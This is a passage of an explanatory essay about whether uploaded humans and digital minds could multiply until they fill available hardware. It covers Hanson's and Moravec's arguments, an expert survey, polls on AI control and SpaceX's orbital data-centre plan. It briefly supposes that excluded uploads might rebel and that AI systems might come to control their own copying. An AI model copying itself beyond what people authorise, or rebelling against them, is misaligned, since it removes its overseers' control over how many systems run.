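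Uploaded humans would do badly there. Moravec thinks they would need a simulated body and surroundings to stay sane, and that the simulation would take far more storage than the mind itself. He expects most of them to give up the simulation to save money, then gradually replace their own thinking with software they buy, until they are no longer human.

But the market only threatens minds that have to pay rent. A mind that owned its hardware and power supply could be as slow and sentimental as it liked. Moravec answers this in his 1997 essay by imagining "conservative" robots that defend the Earth but are helpless against the advancing wave. His answer relies on conquest rather than trade, however, so it depends on whether attackers will have an advantage over defenders, which nobody knows.

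### Values that spread by copying

Hanson argued in his 1994 essay that if children tend to share their parents' values, people who want large families should become more common over the generations. Yet as countries grew rich, people chose to have fewer children than their ancestors, even though they could afford more. This is probably the best real evidence that beings who can multiply may not want to.

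Hanson calls Europe's declining populations a "temporary aberration", caused by surroundings that changed faster than evolution could follow. He mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that averaged nine children per family for a century. At that rate a group multiplies by 4.5 each generation, so 10,000 people would have about 7.6 billion descendants in the ninth generation. Some children would leave or prefer small families, but the group would still grow as long as more than two in nine kept the custom.

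So low birth rates are weak evidence about the very long run. But they show that reluctance to multiply can last for several generations, which is a long time in an economy that doubles every year.

With uploads, Hanson expects evolution to catch up. An upload can make a copy as soon as hardware is available, and the copy starts with exactly the same values. Lenders would also look for people whose values make them likely to repay. Some ventures might pay hugely but would probably leave the copy bankrupt and evicted from its hardware. Most people would refuse to make a copy for such a venture because they would see eviction as death. Someone who saw it as no worse than forgetting a drunken party would accept, and over many such ventures people with that attitude would come to own more.

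Hanson expects the uploads who earn the best long-term return to win out, whether that return comes from more copies, new skills or even leisure. Uploads who copied themselves wildly would be numerous for a while but poor, and would eventually lose out to those who copied themselves only when it was profitable. Uploads who copied themselves too little would also lose out.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to AI systems that companies own. Developers decide what the next model will be like, and customer demand determines how many copies run. There are more chickens than people because people eat chickens and eggs. Similarly, a model with no interest in copying itself could run in billions of copies if it sold well. Evolution would then act mainly on companies and their products. Falling birth rates are also a poor guide here, because parents bear most of the cost of a child, while a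 company makes copies to earn money.

### Sandberg and Hanson on population and wealth

In December 1999, members of an internet mailing list discussed whether storage would run out if uploads wanted to keep all their memories. Hanson (1999) answered that this depended less on how many people uploaded than on how many copies each made.

Sandberg (1999) was less worried. He thought runaway growth was fairly rare, and brief when it happened, because it soon used up its resources. A burst of construction and copying might colonise the solar system, but other activities would then take over. Most of the colonising would be routine work that needed few uploads. Individuals would keep getting richer unless they multiplied faster than the economy grew.

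Hanson's reply (1999) addressed that last condition. For the past few centuries, economies have doubled about every 15 years, faster than people could produce highly trained children, so incomes have risen. For many millennia before that, economies doubled about every 900 years, so populations could easily keep up and most people stayed near subsistence. Uploads could copy themselves faster than the economy grew, even if it doubled every year, so Hanson predicted that incomes would return to subsistence.

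If the economy doubles every year and the population doubles every six months, average income halves every year. If the population doubles only every two years, average income rises by 41% a year. Hanson's reply shows only that the population *could* grow faster than the economy, so he needs his earlier argument about evolving values to show that it would.

The disagreement also matters less for saturation than it seems, because a trillion poor minds would need about as much hardware as a billion rich minds that each used a thousand times as much computing power. Sandberg's richer future would avoid saturation only if its inhabitants spent most of their wealth on things other than computing.

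### People who have enough

People might respond to great wealth by working less and wanting little more. People in rich countries have already taken part of their gains as shorter working hours. Someone whose pay rose by 30% a year could retire in her thirties, and might not care whether the economy ever doubled again. People also want only so much of any particular product, so someone with ten thousand times the usual income doesn't buy ten thousand washing machines.

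Human leisure would do little to slow an economy run by machines, though. People who retire early usually live on investments, and their fund managers would keep paying for new factories. Growth would slow only if the owners stopped reinvesting. Some desires may also have no limit. People might always pay for research that could help them live longer, healthier lives, and the number of weapons a country wants depends on how many its rivals have.

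Others might value untouched matter for its own sake, as people value national parks. An international agreement has banned mining in Antarctica since 1998, which is mildly encouraging, but few companies want to mine under kilometres of ice, so the ban has required little sacrifice. Jupiter would be harder to protect if a growing industry needed its materials. The people who wanted to leave it alone would also need the power to keep everyone else away.

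### Whether restraint has to be universal and permanent

Even if a single expander is enough to cause saturation, the majority can prevent it without everyone's agreement by stopping her while she is still small. In the example of the thousand owners, the other 999 together still have more than 15 times as much machinery as she does after six years, but eight years later she has 16 times as much as they do. So the others have to act early, and their rules have to cover everyone who could grow without their help.

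A ban in one country would not be enough to prevent saturation. China's Ming emperors ended their great ocean voyages in the 1430s, and within a century Portuguese ships had reached the Chinese coast. Hanson similarly argues in a 1994 essay that, without a world government or strong agreements, a ban on uploads would only delay them until another country developed them. Even under a world government, people might go on copying in secret.

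Secret copying couldn't get far towards saturation, however, because although software is easy to hide, the heat from running it is hard to conceal. Machines that used just a billionth of the Sun's output would give off about three times as much heat as the Earth absorbs from sunlight, and anyone else in the solar system with a good infrared telescope could find them.

A single authority that dominated the solar system could therefore probably enforce a limit. It would have no rivals to keep up with, so the pressure to expand would mostly disappear. But it might choose to expand anyway, and a power able to inspect every mine and factory would be dangerous in other ways.

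The limit would also have to last. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. The yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million for the limit to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

The saturation argument is about what happens soon, so restraint doesn't have to be permanent to prove it wrong. This objection would be serious only if the argument were about what happens eventually. A limit with a 0.1% risk of failing each year would have a 74% chance of lasting 300 years, well past Kurzweil's 22nd-century date. The risk might also fall over time. Hanson's argument depends on copies that inherit their values exactly, and an authority could use such copies as inspectors who never changed their minds.

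Hanson would rather tax uploads and their copies than forbid them. A tax would make copying stop sooner, because each copy would have to earn enough to cover the tax as well as its hardware. He warns that especially heavy taxes might be unwise, since uploads who feel shut out of society are more likely to rebel. He also opposes delaying uploads, because computers would keep improving in the meantime and the change would be more sudden.

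### What experts and the public say

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, so the survey is about the experience version of saturation. Participants had to assume that someone uses machine learning to create the first digital mind by 2040. They then estimated how long all digital minds together would take to match various numbers of humans in "welfare capacity", meaning how much they can benefit or suffer.

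| Humans matched | Median estimate | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years |

The means are much longer because a few participants expected growth to take centuries or more.

Ten years looks very fast for a trillion brain-equivalents. Running that many on today's servers would take about 20 times as much energy as the world uses now. Some participants expected chips and software to improve enough to make up much of the difference. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

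Some participants thought that companies would want digital minds' work, that some people would consider it good to create happy minds, or that the minds might want to copy themselves. One concern was that preventing saturation would take more coordination than anyone is likely to achieve in time. Possible obstacles to saturation included bans, limits on how fast companies could produce digital minds, and people's reluctance to create a population that mattered more than their own.

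Caviola and Saad also asked whether a moratorium on digital minds until 2040 would be good, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it. Only 8 of the 65 who answered thought it would be bad. Objections included the risks that countries outside the agreement would pull ahead and that research would go underground. The moratorium might also do nothing to limit machines that can do a person's work without being conscious.

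Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of adults said so and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said too quickly and 2% too slowly.

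Very few Americans want to stop AI completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and most think the United States must develop it faster than China does. Slowing down makes it hard to stay ahead of a rival that doesn't. President Trump has resisted a slowdown for the same reason.

None of these polls asked how many AI systems there should be. Someone could want companies to release new models more slowly and still be happy for them to run a billion copies of the current one. The polls also covered only humans, who may not be the ones making these decisions in a century. The evidence from birth rates and the Ming voyages is also only about humans, who age, die and can't copy themselves. The selection argument is more general, since it applies to any population whose members multiply at different rates and pass on whatever causes the difference. But we can't infer from it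 whether AI systems will control their own copying, or what they will want if they do.

### A million satellites

Companies' plans are more specific than the polls. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million orbiting data centres. It described them as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). A civilisation at that level uses all the energy its star gives off. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that the commission approved the plan in November.

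*FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that each satellite in SpaceX's planned constellation could use up to 250 kilowatts. A million of them could use up to 250 gigawatts, enough to run about 625 million brain-equivalents on today's servers. That is more than twice as many as all the world's data centres could run in 2030. But SpaceX would have to double the constellation about 50 times to use the Sun's whole output.

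SpaceX may never launch anything like a million satellites. It asked the commission to excuse it from the usual deadlines for putting satellites into orbit, and Amazon has called SpaceX's effort a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan". Under the approval, the first satellite must be operating by 25 November 2033. Google is also exploring the idea, and GeekWire names Starcloud, Sophia Space and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin as other companies that want to serve the market. If one company held back, the others could continue.

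Szondy reports that one aim of the plan is to avoid local fights over zoning and permits. Local restrictions may therefore move some data centres into orbit without reducing the total. Amazon's satellite company, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the commission to reject the plan. The commission recorded concerns including collisions, satellites that fail to leave orbit safely, and debris that might hurt people. The approval limits SpaceX to a million satellites, the number it asked for.

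Governments have said more about who should control AI than about how much of it there should be. In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. China's account of talks between Presidents Xi and Trump that month included a similar statement. As of their 2025 survey, Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for digital minds. No government appears to have proposed a limit on the number of digital minds since then. A rule that humans must stay in control would still let people order as many machines as they could afford.
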